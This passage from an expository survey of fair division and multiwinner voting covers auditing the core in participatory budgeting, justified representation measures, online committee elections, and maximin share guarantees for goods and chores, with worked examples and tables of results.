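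*Auditing for Core Stability in Participatory Budgeting* (Munagala, Shen and Wang, 2022) studies how to compute this factor. The auditor looks for the coalition and proposal with the lowest cost per member. This is easy in some cases, such as when every voter approves two projects and exactly one of them has won. A voter then gains only if the proposal includes both projects. The auditor can draw projects as points and voters as lines between them, then use a fast algorithm to find the group of points with the most lines per point.

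In general, the problem is NP-hard, even with approval ballots when all projects cost the same, no voter approves more than six projects, and no project has more than two supporters. Approximating the factor to within 1 + 1/e, about 1.37, is also NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of covering as many elements as possible with a fixed number of sets. The sets become projects and the elements become voters who approve none of the winning projects, so a proposal that covers more elements gains the support of more voters.

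The positive result uses a linear program in which voters can partially join a coalition and proposals can contain fractions of projects. It never underestimates the factor, so if it finds no objection, the list is in the core. Munagala and colleagues show that for approval ballots with equal costs, the program also measures how close the list is to having Lindahl prices, at which no voter could afford anything better.

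If the program finds a fractional objection, a rounding step turns it into an actual coalition and proposal. The factors of the two objections differ by at most a multiple that grows like the logarithm of the number of voters or of projects, whichever is smaller, even with unequal costs and scores. The proved multiple is too large to be useful, since for approval ballots with 100 projects it is 116. For a particular list, however, the auditor gets both an upper bound and an actual objection, and these may be much closer than the proved multiple. The gap can still be large, as in one instance with 2,046 voters where the program reports a factor of at least 10 and the true factor is at most 2.

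This audit measures coalition size. For the utility factor, Munagala and colleagues give only a weaker test, which also lets the voters' entitlements vary by a logarithmic factor.

Skowron offers a certificate that an auditor can check exactly in polynomial time. Each voter splits their share of the budget between approved winners and a reserve, and no winner receives more than its cost. For each losing project, the auditor calculates how much its supporters could offer if they withdrew any payments above a certain price per point and put that money and their reserve into the project at the same price. If the offers total less than the project's cost for every loser, the list is in the core up to one project from the proposal. A list without such a certificate may still be in the core up to one project.

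A list of projects can be in the core and still look wrong. Skowron gives an example with 30 projects of equal cost, ten each in groups A, B and C, and a budget for 20. Of 1,000 voters, 500 approve A and B, 499 approve only A, and one approves everything. The list with all of A and C is in the core, although only one voter approves C. The 499 voters already have everything they want. The 500 voters' share of the budget covers only ten projects, and they already get ten projects they approve. Skowron proposes another condition that rejects this list. Equal Shares always satisfies this condition, and an auditor can check it in polynomial time.

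Faliszewski and colleagues published the ballots of more than 650 real elections, most of them from Poland, which can be used for such audits. Skowron leaves tests of his conditions on election data to future work. They would be worth running because, as Rey and Maly note, large groups of voters who agree on many projects hardly ever occur in real elections. Guarantees for such groups are therefore of little use in judging an actual city's list, whereas an audit of the core covers every coalition, however loosely its members agree.

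## Justified representation: measuring each election by its quota

Guarantees for large groups that agree on several candidates go back to two axioms that Aziz and colleagues introduced in the same work that first applied the core to committees. Justified representation (JR) requires that in any group of at least n/k voters (one quota) who all approve the same candidate, at least one voter approves a winner. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that in any group of at least ℓ quotas who all approve at least ℓ of the same candidates, at least one voter approves at least ℓ winners.

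In one of their examples, 100 voters fill three seats, so a quota is 33.3 voters. Ninety-eight voters approve a and b, one approves only c, and one approves only d. Electing a, c and d meets JR, since every voter approves a winner. It fails EJR, because the 98 voters make up more than two quotas and agree on two candidates, but none of them approves two winners.

Both axioms are weaker than the core. A group that EJR protects could also object under the core by proposing ℓ of the candidates it agrees on. The core also covers coalitions whose members agree on less.

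A greedy rule always meets JR. It elects the candidate with the most supporters, sets those supporters aside and repeats. Suppose a quota of voters with a common candidate still had no winner they supported at the end. That candidate would have had at least a quota of supporters in every round, so the k rounds would have set aside every voter, including this group. PAV and Equal Shares meet EJR. *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (2023) gives an even simpler method that also meets it. The method looks for groups with an unmet claim, starting with the largest claims, and elects a candidate they share. It also meets EJR+, a stronger axiom under which a group of ℓ quotas needs to share only one losing candidate to have a claim.

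The best factor for these axioms is therefore 1, but we learn little about how fair a committee is from whether it passes or fails. Simple approval voting fails JR because it can give every seat to 51% of the voters. The version of PAV that elects one candidate at a time also fails, but in the example by Aziz and colleagues, with 1,199 voters and ten seats, it leaves out 120 voters, just over the quota of 119.9.

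### Groups just below the quota

Committees that satisfy JR can also look unfair. *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting* (Becker and Frank, 2025) describes an election with ten voters and two seats, so the quota is five. Voters 1 to 4 all approve one candidate, and voters 7 to 10 all approve another. A committee that contains neither candidate and represents only voters 5 and 6 still satisfies JR, because each group of four is one voter short of the quota.

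Becker and Frank multiply the quota by alpha and lower alpha below 1 until no committee qualifies. For JR, a committee's value is the size of the largest group that shares a candidate but has no winner, divided by the quota. The committee that ignores both groups has a value of 4/5. Electing the two groups' candidates leaves at most two voters without a winner, so the value is at most 2/5. The lowest value any committee reaches is a benchmark for that election.

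In another of their examples, a company has four locations with five employees each and wants a committee of three, so a quota is 6.7 people. Each location has a manager, a salesperson, an engineer and two students. Everyone approves their local representative. The managers, salespeople and engineers also each approve one candidate for their role, while the students approve only the local representative.

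PAV elects three local representatives, which leaves out a whole location and gives a value of 5/6.7, or 0.75. Electing the three role candidates leaves out only the students. At most two of them share a candidate, so the value is 0.3. Becker and Frank consider the second result fairer, but that is debatable, because it leaves eight people without an approved winner instead of five. The value depends only on the largest group, so four overlooked pairs give a lower value than one overlooked group of five.

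Casey and Elkind proved in 2025 that every election has a committee that qualifies for any alpha above k/(k + 1), even under EJR+. As with the core, no smaller bound holds for all elections. Many elections allow much lower values, but the usual rules can elect committees with much higher ones. Becker and Frank give the example of a square grid of 36 voters who fill five seats. Each of the six rows shares a candidate, and so does each of the first five columns. All candidates have six supporters, so PAV, sequential Phragmén and other rules may elect five row candidates. This leaves the sixth row without a winner and gives a value of 5/6. Electing the five column candidates also leaves out six voters, but no two of them share a candidate, so the value is only 5/36. In larger grids, the gap between the two values approaches 1.

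The best committee for JR may not be the best one for EJR. Suppose 20 voters fill four seats, so a quota is five voters. Sixteen voters approve the same four candidates, and the other four approve only a fifth. Electing the fifth candidate and three of the others gives every voter a winner they approve, so the JR value is zero. The best possible EJR value is 0.8. If the sixteen get only three winners, a group of 0.8 times four quotas lacks a fourth winner. If they get all four, the other four voters, who make up 0.8 of a quota, have no winner.

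Computing a committee's value for JR takes only counting, but finding the best committee is NP-hard. Becker and Frank give an integer linear program for finding it, which has to be solved for different group sizes, up to the quota. The problem is easier for some kinds of elections, such as those where voters can be ordered in a line so that each candidate's supporters are next to one another. An algorithm can then move along the line and elect a candidate whenever the voters so far include too large a group without a winner. Of the candidates the current voter approves, it picks the one whose supporters extend furthest along the line. If it elects more than k candidates, alpha is too low.

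When each voter backs one party, the D'Hondt method achieves the best value even for EJR. A party with p supporters and w seats contributes a value of p/(w + 1) divided by the quota. D'Hondt gives each seat to the party with the highest p/(w + 1), which keeps the largest of these values as low as possible.

Becker and Frank also generated 6,400 random elections from each of two statistical models. The best value for EJR was often closer to 0 than to 1. PAV, Equal Shares and sequential Phragmén usually came close to it, but in some elections, mostly larger ones, all three had values more than four times the best. So computing the best value can give an election office information that a pass on EJR doesn't.

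### How many members of a group have a winner

In *The Degree of (Extended) Justified Representation and Its Optimization*, Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2024) keep the quota unchanged and ask for more than one satisfied member in each group. A committee has a JR degree of c if every group with a claim under JR has at least c members who approve a winner. It has an EJR degree of c if every group with a claim to ℓ winners has at least c members who each approve at least ℓ winners.

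Suppose four voters fill one seat. All of them approve a, three approve b, two approve c and one approves d. Only the whole electorate has a claim, and at least one voter approves each candidate, so electing any of the four meets JR. The degree is 4 for a, 3 for b, 2 for c and 1 for d.

The degree can't exceed the quota, rounded up. The greedy rule guarantees a degree of at least n/k². If 100 voters fill five seats, that means at least four voters in every group of 20 who share a candidate approve of a winner. Suppose only three did. The other 17 would share a losing candidate, so the greedy rule would have covered at least 20 voters in the first round and at least 17 new ones in each of the other four. That is at least 88 voters, and the 17 left over would bring the total to 105, more than the 100 in the election. The greedy rule therefore reaches at least 1/k of the best possible degree.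 For EJR, a search that swaps one candidate at a time to raise the PAV score reaches at least 1/(k + 1). Tao and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better in general, unless P = NP.

For JR, both measures depend on how many of a losing candidate's supporters approve none of the winners. The minimal quota counts these supporters for every losing candidate, but the degree counts them only for candidates with at least a quota of supporters. In the one-seat election, both measures therefore rank the candidates in the same order. In the company, no candidate has a quota of supporters, so the degree is the same for every committee. The degree suits voters who accept the quota as the right threshold and want more members of large groups to have a winner they approve. Voters who find the threshold arbitrary are better served by the minimal quota.

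A high degree is also different from a high average. Tao and colleagues give an example with nine voters and three seats. One committee gives six voters three winners each and the other three voters none. Another gives the six voters two winners each and the other three voters one each. Among groups with a claim to one winner, the lowest average is 2 under the first committee and 5/3 under the second, but only the second gives every voter a winner.

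### Candidates who arrive one at a time

A rule can always meet EJR if it has all the ballots before it fills a seat, but a hiring board that must accept or reject each applicant immediately doesn't have them. Do, Hervouin and colleagues (2022), in *Online Approval Committee Elections*, show that no rule can guarantee EJR in that setting. An example with two voters and two seats shows why. Voter 1 approves the first applicant, a, and voter 2 approves the second, b. The board has to accept a, because voter 1 makes up a full quota and may not approve anyone else. It has to accept b for the same reason. Then c and d arrive, and both voters approve both of them. EJR now requires at least one voter to have two approved winners, but each has only one and the seats are full.

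Do and colleagues prove that a rule can still approximate EJR by protecting only groups that exceed the usual size by some factor. Their Greedy Budgeting rule also exactly satisfies an axiom between JR and EJR, which allows a group's ℓ winners to be spread across its members' ballots. Voters start with equal budgets, as under Equal Shares, and the board accepts an applicant whenever the supporters can pay for a seat. If a group of ℓ quotas had fewer than ℓ winners, it would always have had enough money for another seat, so it would have bought all ℓ candidates its members jointly support as they arrived.

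The approximation fails when voters give scores. In *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin (2025) prove that no online rule can then guarantee any of three relaxations of EJR, whatever the factor. The first promises a group only a fraction of the utility it deserves, the second lets a group add up to k − 1 extra candidates before comparing its utility with what it deserves, and the third gives a claim only to larger groups.

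Suppose there are two seats and all voters agree on the scores. The first applicant scores 1, the second 1,000 and the third 1,000,000. The board must accept the first in case nobody else is any good, and the second because 1 is so much less than 1,000. It then has no seat for the third, and the voters get about a thousandth of what they deserve. Larger jumps between scores can make this fraction arbitrarily small. Requiring a larger group doesn't help, because the whole electorate already agrees. Allowing an extra candidate doesn't help either if the applicants arrive in pairs with these scores. With approval ballots, the first two acceptable applicants would have been as good as any others.

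Greedy Budgeting still guarantees that, in every quota of voters who give the same applicant a positive score, at least one voter gets positive utility. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin also propose an online version of Equal Shares for applicants who arrive in random order. The board rejects the first 37% but uses them to form a reference committee, and later accepts applicants who would displace its members. If each voter likes at most one applicant, the result meets EJR with a probability of at least 1/e^k when there are many applicants, which is 13.5% for two seats and less than 1% for five. The method did better in their experiments, but Greedy Budgeting is the better choice for anyone who needs a guarantee.

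### Representation and efficiency

JR can also greatly reduce total utility. Suppose 100 voters fill 100 seats, so the quota is one voter. Ten voters approve the same 100 candidates, and the other 90 each approve one candidate of their own. JR requires a seat for each of the 90, so the ten get only ten winners, and total utility is 190 instead of 1,000. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Justified Representation*, prove that with k seats, the highest possible total utility can be about √k/2 times the highest under JR, and no more than that when k is large. Requiring JR never reduces the highest possible number of voters with at least one winner, and requiring EJR reduces it by at most a quarter.

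Pareto efficiency is a weaker requirement than maximum total utility, and PAV satisfies both it and EJR, but computing PAV is NP-hard. In May, *Pareto Optimality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) noted that nobody knew a polynomial-time rule that satisfied even JR and Pareto efficiency together, although each is easy to achieve alone. In September, Dong (2026) proved in *Jointly Satisfying Pareto Optimality and Justified Representation is NP-Hard* that no such rule exists unless P = NP.

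The proof turns a known hard puzzle into an election. The puzzle is to decide, given 3t elements and a list of triples, whether t of the triples cover every element exactly once. Dong makes six copies of it, with a voter for each element in each copy, and adds eleven other ordinary voters. Every triple in every copy becomes a candidate whom its three voters approve. Any three ordinary voters also share four filler candidates. One last voter approves all the triples and no fillers. There are 6t + 4 seats, and a quota is three voters.

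Under JR, at most two ordinary voters have no winner, because any three share a filler. Each winner has exactly three ordinary supporters, which makes 18t + 12 approvals among 18t + 11 ordinary voters, so at most three of these voters can have more than one winner. If the puzzle has a solution, then for any JR committee, another committee built mostly from the solution's triples gives every ordinary voter at least as many winners and the last voter at least 6t − 2. A JR committee that is also Pareto efficient must therefore give the last voter at least that many. If the puzzle has no solution, no JR committee can do so, because after dropping at most three overlapping winners, some copy would contain t triples that solve the puzzle. So anyone who can compute a committee with both properties can tell whether the puzzle has a solution by counting the last voter's winners.

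ChatGPT Astra found the initial proof, and Dong verified and rewrote it. The theorem also applies to any stronger axiom that is compatible with Pareto efficiency, such as the core. The polynomial-time search based on the harmonic entropy rule therefore can't always return a Pareto efficient committee unless P = NP.

*Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* relaxes efficiency instead of representation. Its algorithm first finds a committee with fractions of seats that maximises a smoothed PAV score, then rounds it to whole seats, and then makes single swaps until none raises the PAV score by 1/(2k²) or more. The rounding preserves the overall score, and the swaps ensure EJR+. No other committee, even one with fractions of seats, can give every voter 1.35 times as much utility as the final committee does, because its smoothed score would exceed the maximum.

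| Method | Running time | EJR | Factor for efficiency against fractional committees | Guaranteed share of the best PAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAV | NP-hard | yes | 1.35 | 100% |
| Single swaps from any committee | polynomial | yes | 2 | 67% |
| Rounding without swaps (Dudycz and colleagues, 2020) | polynomial | no, fails even JR | 1 | 79% |
| Rounding, then swaps | polynomial | yes | 1.35 | 79% |

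No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 79% of the best PAV score unless P = NP. In August 2026, Jin, Liu and Tao found an election where no committee satisfies both JR and exact efficiency against fractional committees, so the factor of 1.35 might still improve, but it can't be lowered to 1 for every election.

Compared with committees of whole seats, the algorithm's result is very close to Pareto efficient. If another committee dominates it, at least one voter who already has an approved winner has the same number of approved winners under both. So, unlike Equal Shares, the algorithm can't miss a change that benefits every voter. It may still miss one that helps some voters and hurts none, and checking whether such a change exists is computationally hard.

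## Maximin shares: how much of a fair share of goods can be guaranteed

A winning candidate or project serves everyone who approves it, but when heirs divide an estate, each good goes to only one of them. The usual benchmark is the maximin share, the most a person can secure by dividing the goods into one bundle per person and receiving the worst bundle. The factor is the fraction of this share that everyone is guaranteed to get, so a larger factor is fairer.

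Suppose three heirs divide six goods, and one of them values the goods at 9, 7, 5, 5, 2 and 2. The total is 30, but this heir can't make three bundles worth 10 each. The bundle with the first good is worth either 9 or at least 11, and in the second case at most 19 is left for the other two. The best division is 9 + 2, 7 + 2 and 5 + 5. Its least valuable bundle is worth 9, so the heir's maximin share is 9. The other heirs' shares depend on their own values. The calculation assumes that a bundle is worth the sum of its goods, which is reasonable for most estates but not for goods that are worth more together, such as a pair of shoes.

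With two people, both can always get their full maximin share. One divides the goods into two bundles as evenly as possible by their own values, and the other chooses. The chooser gets at least half of the total by their own values, and either bundle gives the divider at least their maximin share.

### Half a share by filling bags

Ezra and Garbuz use four people and eleven goods, *a* to *k*. Persons 1 and 2 value the goods the same way, and so do persons 3 and 4.

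| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| Persons 3 and 4 | 1 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 |

Each row adds up to 84, so nobody's share can exceed 21. Persons 1 and 2 can reach 21 with the bundles *abc*, *def*, *ghi* and *jk*, and persons 3 and 4 can reach it with *dgj*, *aek*, *bh* and *cfi*. All four shares are therefore 21.

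A simple algorithm from the survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) guarantees everyone at least half of their maximin share. If a single good is worth at least half a share to someone, that person takes it and leaves. Here person 1 can take *b* and person 3 can take *k*. We then put the other goods into a bag one at a time until the bag is worth at least half a share to someone. After *a*, *c* and *d*, the bag is worth 14 to person 2 and 16 to person 4, so we can give it to person 2. Person 4 gets everything else, which is worth 35 to them.

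The first step doesn't lower anyone else's share, because each of the others can take their own division, drop the bundle that contained the missing good, and still have enough bundles for the people who remain. After this step, every remaining good is worth less than half a share to everyone left. Before the last good goes into a bag, the bag is worth less than half a share to the others, and that good adds less than another half, so they lose less than one share per bag. The goods were worth at least one share per person at the start, so enough remains for the last person.

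The same argument gives a stronger guarantee when the goods are small. If no good is worth more than a tenth of a share to anyone, filling the bags guarantees everyone nine tenths of their share. Large goods are therefore the main obstacle to a better guarantee.

### Why some person may have to get less

In the example with eleven goods, persons 3 and 4 value *abc*, *def* and *ghi* at only 20 each and *jk* at 24. If persons 1 and 2 divide the goods into these bundles, only *jk* is good enough for persons 3 and 4, and both of them need a bundle. The same problem arises if persons 3 and 4 divide the goods into *dgj*, *aek*, *cfi* and *bh*, because persons 1 and 2 value the first three at 20 each and only *bh* at 24.

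Ezra and Garbuz had a computer check all 4^11 ways to hand out the goods, about 4.2 million. In every one, somebody gets at most 20. The best division gives *abc* and *jk* to persons 1 and 2, who get 21 each, and *def* and *ghi* to persons 3 and 4, who get 20 each. No rule can therefore guarantee more than 20/21 of the maximin share, or about 95%.

The original counterexamples by Kurokawa and colleagues fall short by only tiny amounts. The previous record was 39/40, which Feige, Sapir and Tauber reached in 2021 with three people and nine goods. They also proved that full shares always exist when there are at most five more goods than people. With four people, full shares always exist for at most ten goods but may not exist for eleven.

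Deciding whether a particular estate allows full shares can be very hard. *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is Δ₂ᴾ-complete* (2026) shows that this question is among the hardest problems a computer could solve quickly if it had instant answers to NP problems. Even computing one person's maximin share is NP-hard, although fast methods can approximate it as closely as desired.

### From 2/3 to 7/9

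All the later guarantees for any number of people are proved by first reducing the problem to the case where everyone ranks the goods in the same order. We sort each person's values from highest to lowest and treat the kth value as their value for an imaginary good k. Once the imaginary goods are assigned, people choose real goods in the order of those numbers, so whoever received good 5 makes the fifth choice. Only four goods are gone by then, so at least one of this person's five favourites is left, and it is worth at least as much to them as good 5. The shared ranking makes it easier to say which goods a person can safely take.

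Suppose n people remain, and one of them values goods n and n + 1 together at alpha of a share or more, where alpha is the target. We can give that person the two goods and remove them without lowering anyone else's share. When any other person divides the goods into n bundles, two of the top n + 1 goods must be in the same bundle. They can swap those two for goods n and n + 1, which are no better, and drop that bundle. The other n − 1 bundles are worth at least as much as before. The same argument works for the three goods from 2n − 1 to 2n + 1 and the four from 3n − 2 to 3n + 1. If none of these sets meets anyone's target, everyone values each good after the first n at less than alpha/2 of a share, each good after the first 2n at less than alpha/3, and each good after the first 3n at less than alpha/4.

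This already gives the factor of 2/3 that Kurokawa and colleagues first proved. With a target of 2/3, each remaining good is worth less than 2/3 of a share, and each good after the first n is worth less than 1/3. We put each of the top n goods in its own bag and fill the bags with the smaller goods. A bag is worth less than 2/3 to everyone until its last good goes in, and that good adds less than 1/3. Each finished bag is therefore worth less than a full share to everyone still waiting, so there is enough for all.

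Ghodsi and colleagues raised the factor to 3/4 in 2018. *Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation* (Akrami, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler version, in which each bag starts with two of the top 2n goods, the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. The remaining goods are worth less than 1/4 of a share each, so a bag that needs them never exceeds 3/4 + 1/4, or one full share. The difficult case is when a starting pair is already worth more than a full share to someone. The better good in that pair is then worth more than 2/3 to that person, so their own division must keep such goods in separate bundles. The proof uses this to limit how much value the person can lose.

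The gains were small for the next few years. Garg and Taki (2019), in *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Shares*, added 1/(12n) to 3/4, and Akrami, Garg and colleagues added 3/(16n − 4), or 1/36 if that is smaller. With ten people, these guarantees are 0.758 and 0.769, but both shrink towards 3/4 as the group grows. Akrami and Garg (2023), in *Breaking the 3/4 Barrier for Approximate Maximin Share*, were the first to beat 3/4 by a fixed amount for any number of people. The gain was 3/3836, less than a tenth of a percentage point. They added the safe sets of four goods and made sure each bag contains only one of the top n goods.

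In October 2025, Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues reached a guarantee of 10/13, about 0.769, in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations*. Their method allows sets that are not quite safe, meaning that giving one away can slightly lower other people's shares. When it gives someone a small set of goods, it makes the last good as poor as possible, so that better goods remain for others. The proof tracks whose shares fall and by how much, because the pattern of values that causes a loss also makes up for part of it later. The method can also reassign a set after the first phase if several people would accept it.

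*A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations* (Huang and Zhou, November 2025) raised the factor to 7/9, about 0.778, which is still the best known factor that holds for any number of people. With k people left, the algorithm first tries to satisfy someone with goods 1 and k + 1. If that fails, it tries goods 1, k + 1 and 2k + 1, and then adds goods to those three until someone accepts.

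The proof follows one waiting person and an imaginary set of bundles, which starts as a copy of that person's own division. Whenever someone else leaves with real goods, the proof deletes some imaginary goods and rearranges the rest into one bundle fewer. The best remaining real good must always be worth at least as much as the best imaginary one, the second best at least as much as the second best, and so on. Some imaginary bundles may fall below a full share. Earlier proofs were designed to avoid this, but Huang and Zhou allow it and limit the shortfall by moving small goods between bundles.

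The algorithm doesn't need anyone's maximin share as input. It first sets each person's target at 1/n of their total value, which is never below their maximin share, and then reruns with lower targets for anyone left without a bundle. Huang and Zhou prove that no target ever drops below the person's maximin share and that the number of reruns is polynomial. They also verified their main results in Lean.

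| Factor | Decimal value | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.500 | remove large goods, then fill bags |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | start each bag with one of the top n goods |
| 3/4 | 0.750 | start each bag with two of the top 2n goods |
| 3/4 + 3/3836 | 0.751 | safe sets of four, one top good per bag |
| 10/13 | 0.769 | small sets that may slightly lower others' shares |
| 7/9 | 0.778 | imaginary bundles that may fall below a full share |

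Some groups can be guaranteed more. The guarantee has risen from Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang's 2/3 to 11/12 for three people and 4/5 for four. If everybody has the same values, everyone can always get a full share, because a division that suits one person suits them all. Garg and Shahkar (2025), in *Improved MMS Approximations for Few Agent Types*, guarantee 4/5 if people have only two different sets of values, or types, as in the example with eleven goods. They start from the more common type's division, rearrange it so that each bundle has exactly one top good, and give that type the bundles the other type values least. They also guarantee 16/21 for three types, but this is now lower than the general guarantee of 7/9.

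### Why large groups are easier

The failure in the example with eleven goods disappears if we double the number of people and include two copies of every good. There are then eight people, four of each type, and each person's maximin share is still 21. The four people of the first type can divide one full set of goods into four bundles that they each value at 21, and the other four can do the same with the second set.

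Feige and Grinberg conjectured in *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy* (2026), posted on 3 November, that the best possible factor always tends to 1 as the number of people grows. They proved only a weaker version, in which one can select n people from a slightly larger pool and give each of them almost their full share. On 24 November, two groups posted proofs of the full conjecture. Biaoshuai Tao had told Feige the day before that his group had a proof, and the groups agreed to publish together without seeing each other's work.

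Feige and Grinberg (2026), in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*, generalise the idea behind the twin families. They first assume that all goods are fairly large, so no bundle contains more than a fixed number of them. They then round the values to a fixed number of levels. If there are also only a few kinds of goods, they can take any two types of people, cut one type's division into small blocks, and rearrange the goods in each block into the same number of bundles for the other type. In the family example, a block is one full set of goods, which makes four bundles for either type.

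The size of these blocks doesn't depend on the number of people. Feige and Grinberg derive this from Dickson's lemma, the result that any collection of lists of whole numbers has only finitely many minimal members. Their explicit bound is very large. For the family example, which has eight kinds of goods and at most three goods per bundle, it is about 11 million bundles per block, although four are enough.

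With two types, they start from the more common type's division and convert blocks until fewer than one block's worth of people of the other type are still waiting. These people value the remaining bundles at a full share or more on average, so a fixed fraction of the bundles suits them. In a large group, that fraction includes enough bundles for everyone still waiting, and the common type gets the rest. With more types, they use a linear program to choose which blocks to convert for each type.

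So far, everyone gets their full share of the rounded values. The loss comes from the rounding and from small goods, which make the general proof much longer. Feige and Grinberg report that the two OpenAI models they used, ChatGPT-6.1 Sol and ChatGPT-6.0 Astra, failed for many hours until the authors supplied new ideas such as the blocks.

### A linear program with two cases

Lin, Liu and colleagues found the other proof in *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations* (2026), which also covers chores and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed accuracy. They scale the values so that every share is 1 and everyone can divide the goods into n bundles worth exactly 1 each. For each person, they list candidate bundles worth nearly 1, including the n bundles in that person's own division. A linear program spreads a total weight of 1 over each person's candidates.

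Different people's candidates contain the same goods, so the program has to limit demand. Everyone ranks the goods in the same order, so a person who asks for good 10 will accept any of the first nine instead. It is therefore enough if, for every j, people ask for at most j of the first j goods in total. The program finds the smallest λ for which they ask for at most λ × j of them. λ = 1 always works, because people can put weight 1/n on each bundle in their own division and so ask for 1/n of every good.

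The proof then depends on the slack, n × (1 − λ), which is roughly the number of shares that the program can leave unused. If the slack is at least 1,536 × (log₂ n)², Lin and colleagues round the weights so that almost everyone gets one whole candidate. They enforce the limits on demand at only a few positions, because a linear program with few constraints has a solution with few fractional weights. To keep demand within the limits at the positions in between, they first reduce every fractional weight slightly. Each round at least halves the number of fractional weights, and at the end at most 768 × (log₂ n)² people have no bundle.

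The algorithm then hands out the goods with gaps. If λ is 0.9, the first request gets good 2, the second gets good 3, and so on, which leaves one good in every ten unused. Everyone values the unused goods at no less than the slack. Each bag filled from them uses up goods worth less than 2 to anyone still waiting, so there is enough for everyone without a bundle.

If the slack is small, Lin and colleagues use the dual of the linear program, which gives each good a price, with the prices adding up to n. The slack equals the sum, over all people, of 1 minus the price of their lowest-priced candidate, so almost nobody has a candidate priced far below 1. Because the candidates include bundles with a few small goods missing, the prices of small goods must be close to zero. Nearly everyone therefore agrees on one set of valuable goods, and all other goods together are worth only a tiny part of the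 total to them.

A bundle can contain only a few valuable goods, so this case resembles the twin families. Lin and colleagues round the values to a few levels and group people whose rounded values agree at certain positions, so that one member's division works for the whole group. If a group makes up 30% of the people, about 30% of the bundles come from its division. Every division uses each good exactly once, so this mix requires about as many goods of each kind as there are. The algorithm sets aside a small fraction of the people to handle the mismatches. They receive the less valuable goods or, if those are not worth enough to them, bundles that the groups don't need.

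### How fast the loss shrinks

Lin and colleagues prove that the shortfall from a full share is at most of order (log log n / log n)^(1/8), which shrinks extremely slowly as the number of people, n, grows. They don't give the constant, but if it were 1, the guarantee for a billion people would be only about 20% of a full share, and it would exceed 7/9 only when n had about a million digits. For any real group, 7/9 is therefore still the best guarantee, except in the special cases of three or four people or two types.

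Ezra and Garbuz prove that for every large number of people n, there is an instance in which every allocation leaves someone short of their maximin share by at least a fraction of order 1/(log n)². Feige, Sapir and Tauber had proved this only for a fraction of 1/n⁴. With a million people, the new bound is about six billionths of a share, so the fraction that can always be guaranteed could be anywhere between 7/9 and almost exactly 1.

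In the construction, each person has a set of k labels out of 2k, where k is about 8 × log n. The sets come from an error-correcting code, so any two people differ in at least a quarter of their labels. The large values of the goods force nearly every bundle into a fixed pattern, except for two bundles with special goods P and Q. Whoever gets Q needs almost all of the goods that match their own labels. Each of these goods has a partner, and nearly all the partners end up in the bundle with P. Whoever gets P can accept only a few partners that don't match their own labels. To both get their shares, the two people would therefore need nearly the same labels, which the code rules out. Each share is worth 204k³, and somebody always misses it by more than k/24, so the shortfall is at least on the order of 1/(log n)² of the share.

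In these instances, the number of goods exceeds the number of people, n, by only order log n. Feige proved at the same time that everyone can always get a full share if the excess is below some smaller multiple of log n, so the excess needed for a counterexample grows with n.

Another approach avoids the factor by lowering the benchmark, calculating each person's share as if more people were dividing the goods. Budish's version adds one person. Nobody knows whether it is always achievable, though it is for four people. Feige and Grinberg prove that everyone can get the resulting share in full if the number of imaginary people added is of order (log n)².

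### Chores

For chores, each person divides the tasks into n bundles so that the most burdensome bundle is as light as possible, and its burden is their maximin share. The factor is now at least 1, and a smaller factor is fairer. According to *Exact MMS Allocations under Personalized Bivalued Valuations* (2026), the guarantee improved from 2 in 2017 to 4/3, then 11/9, then 13/11 (about 1.18), which Huang and Segal-Halevi proved in 2023. Dividing chores evenly is the same problem as assigning jobs to identical machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible, and the best guarantees build on scheduling algorithms.

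No rule can guarantee everyone a cost below 31/30 of their share. Ezra and Garbuz show this with the same four people, eleven items and bundles as before. Everyone's share is 90. For each type of person, three of the other type's four bundles cost 93 or 94, and only one costs less than 90. Since there are two people of each type, any division into either type's four bundles leaves somebody with a cost of at least 93, and a computer search found no division that does better.

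The factor again tends to 1 as the group grows. Lin and colleagues turn the chores into goods by scaling costs so that each person's share is 1, then giving each chore a value of 2 minus its cost. They add chores that cost nothing and rearrange each person's division until every bundle has the same number of items, K, and costs only slightly more than 1. Each of these bundles is worth nearly 2K − 1 as goods, and the algorithm for goods gives everyone a bundle worth almost that much. No item is worth more than 2, so everyone receives at least K items. There are only K × n items, so everyone receives exactly K. The cost of a bundle is 2K minus its value, which is only slightly more than 1. The bound on the loss shrinks even more slowly than for goods, with an exponent of 1/24 instead of 1/8.

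| People | Goods: guaranteed | Goods: upper limit | Chores: guaranteed | Chores: lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11/12 | 39/40 | 19/18 | 44/43 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 20/21 | 13/11 | 31/30 |
| Any number | 7/9 | 20/21 | 13/11 | 31/30 |
| Growing without limit | tends to 1 | 1 minus order 1/(log n)² | tends to 1 | 1 plus order 1/(log n)² |

### What rankings and comparisons can achieve

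All these guarantees assume that people can put a number on every good. Many people would find it easier to rank the goods, but a rule that uses only rankings can guarantee much less. Suppose four people rank a large number of goods in the same order, from good 1, the best, downwards. If we order the people by the best good each receives, the second person gets nothing better than good 2, the third nothing better than good 3, and the fourth nothing better than good 4.

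- The first person may value all goods equally, and then a full share is a quarter of the goods.
- The second person may think that good 1 is worth a full share and that the others are all equally valuable. A full share is then a third of the other goods.
- The third person may think the same of goods 1 and 2, and would then need half of the others.
- The fourth may think the same of goods 1 to 3, and would then need all the others.

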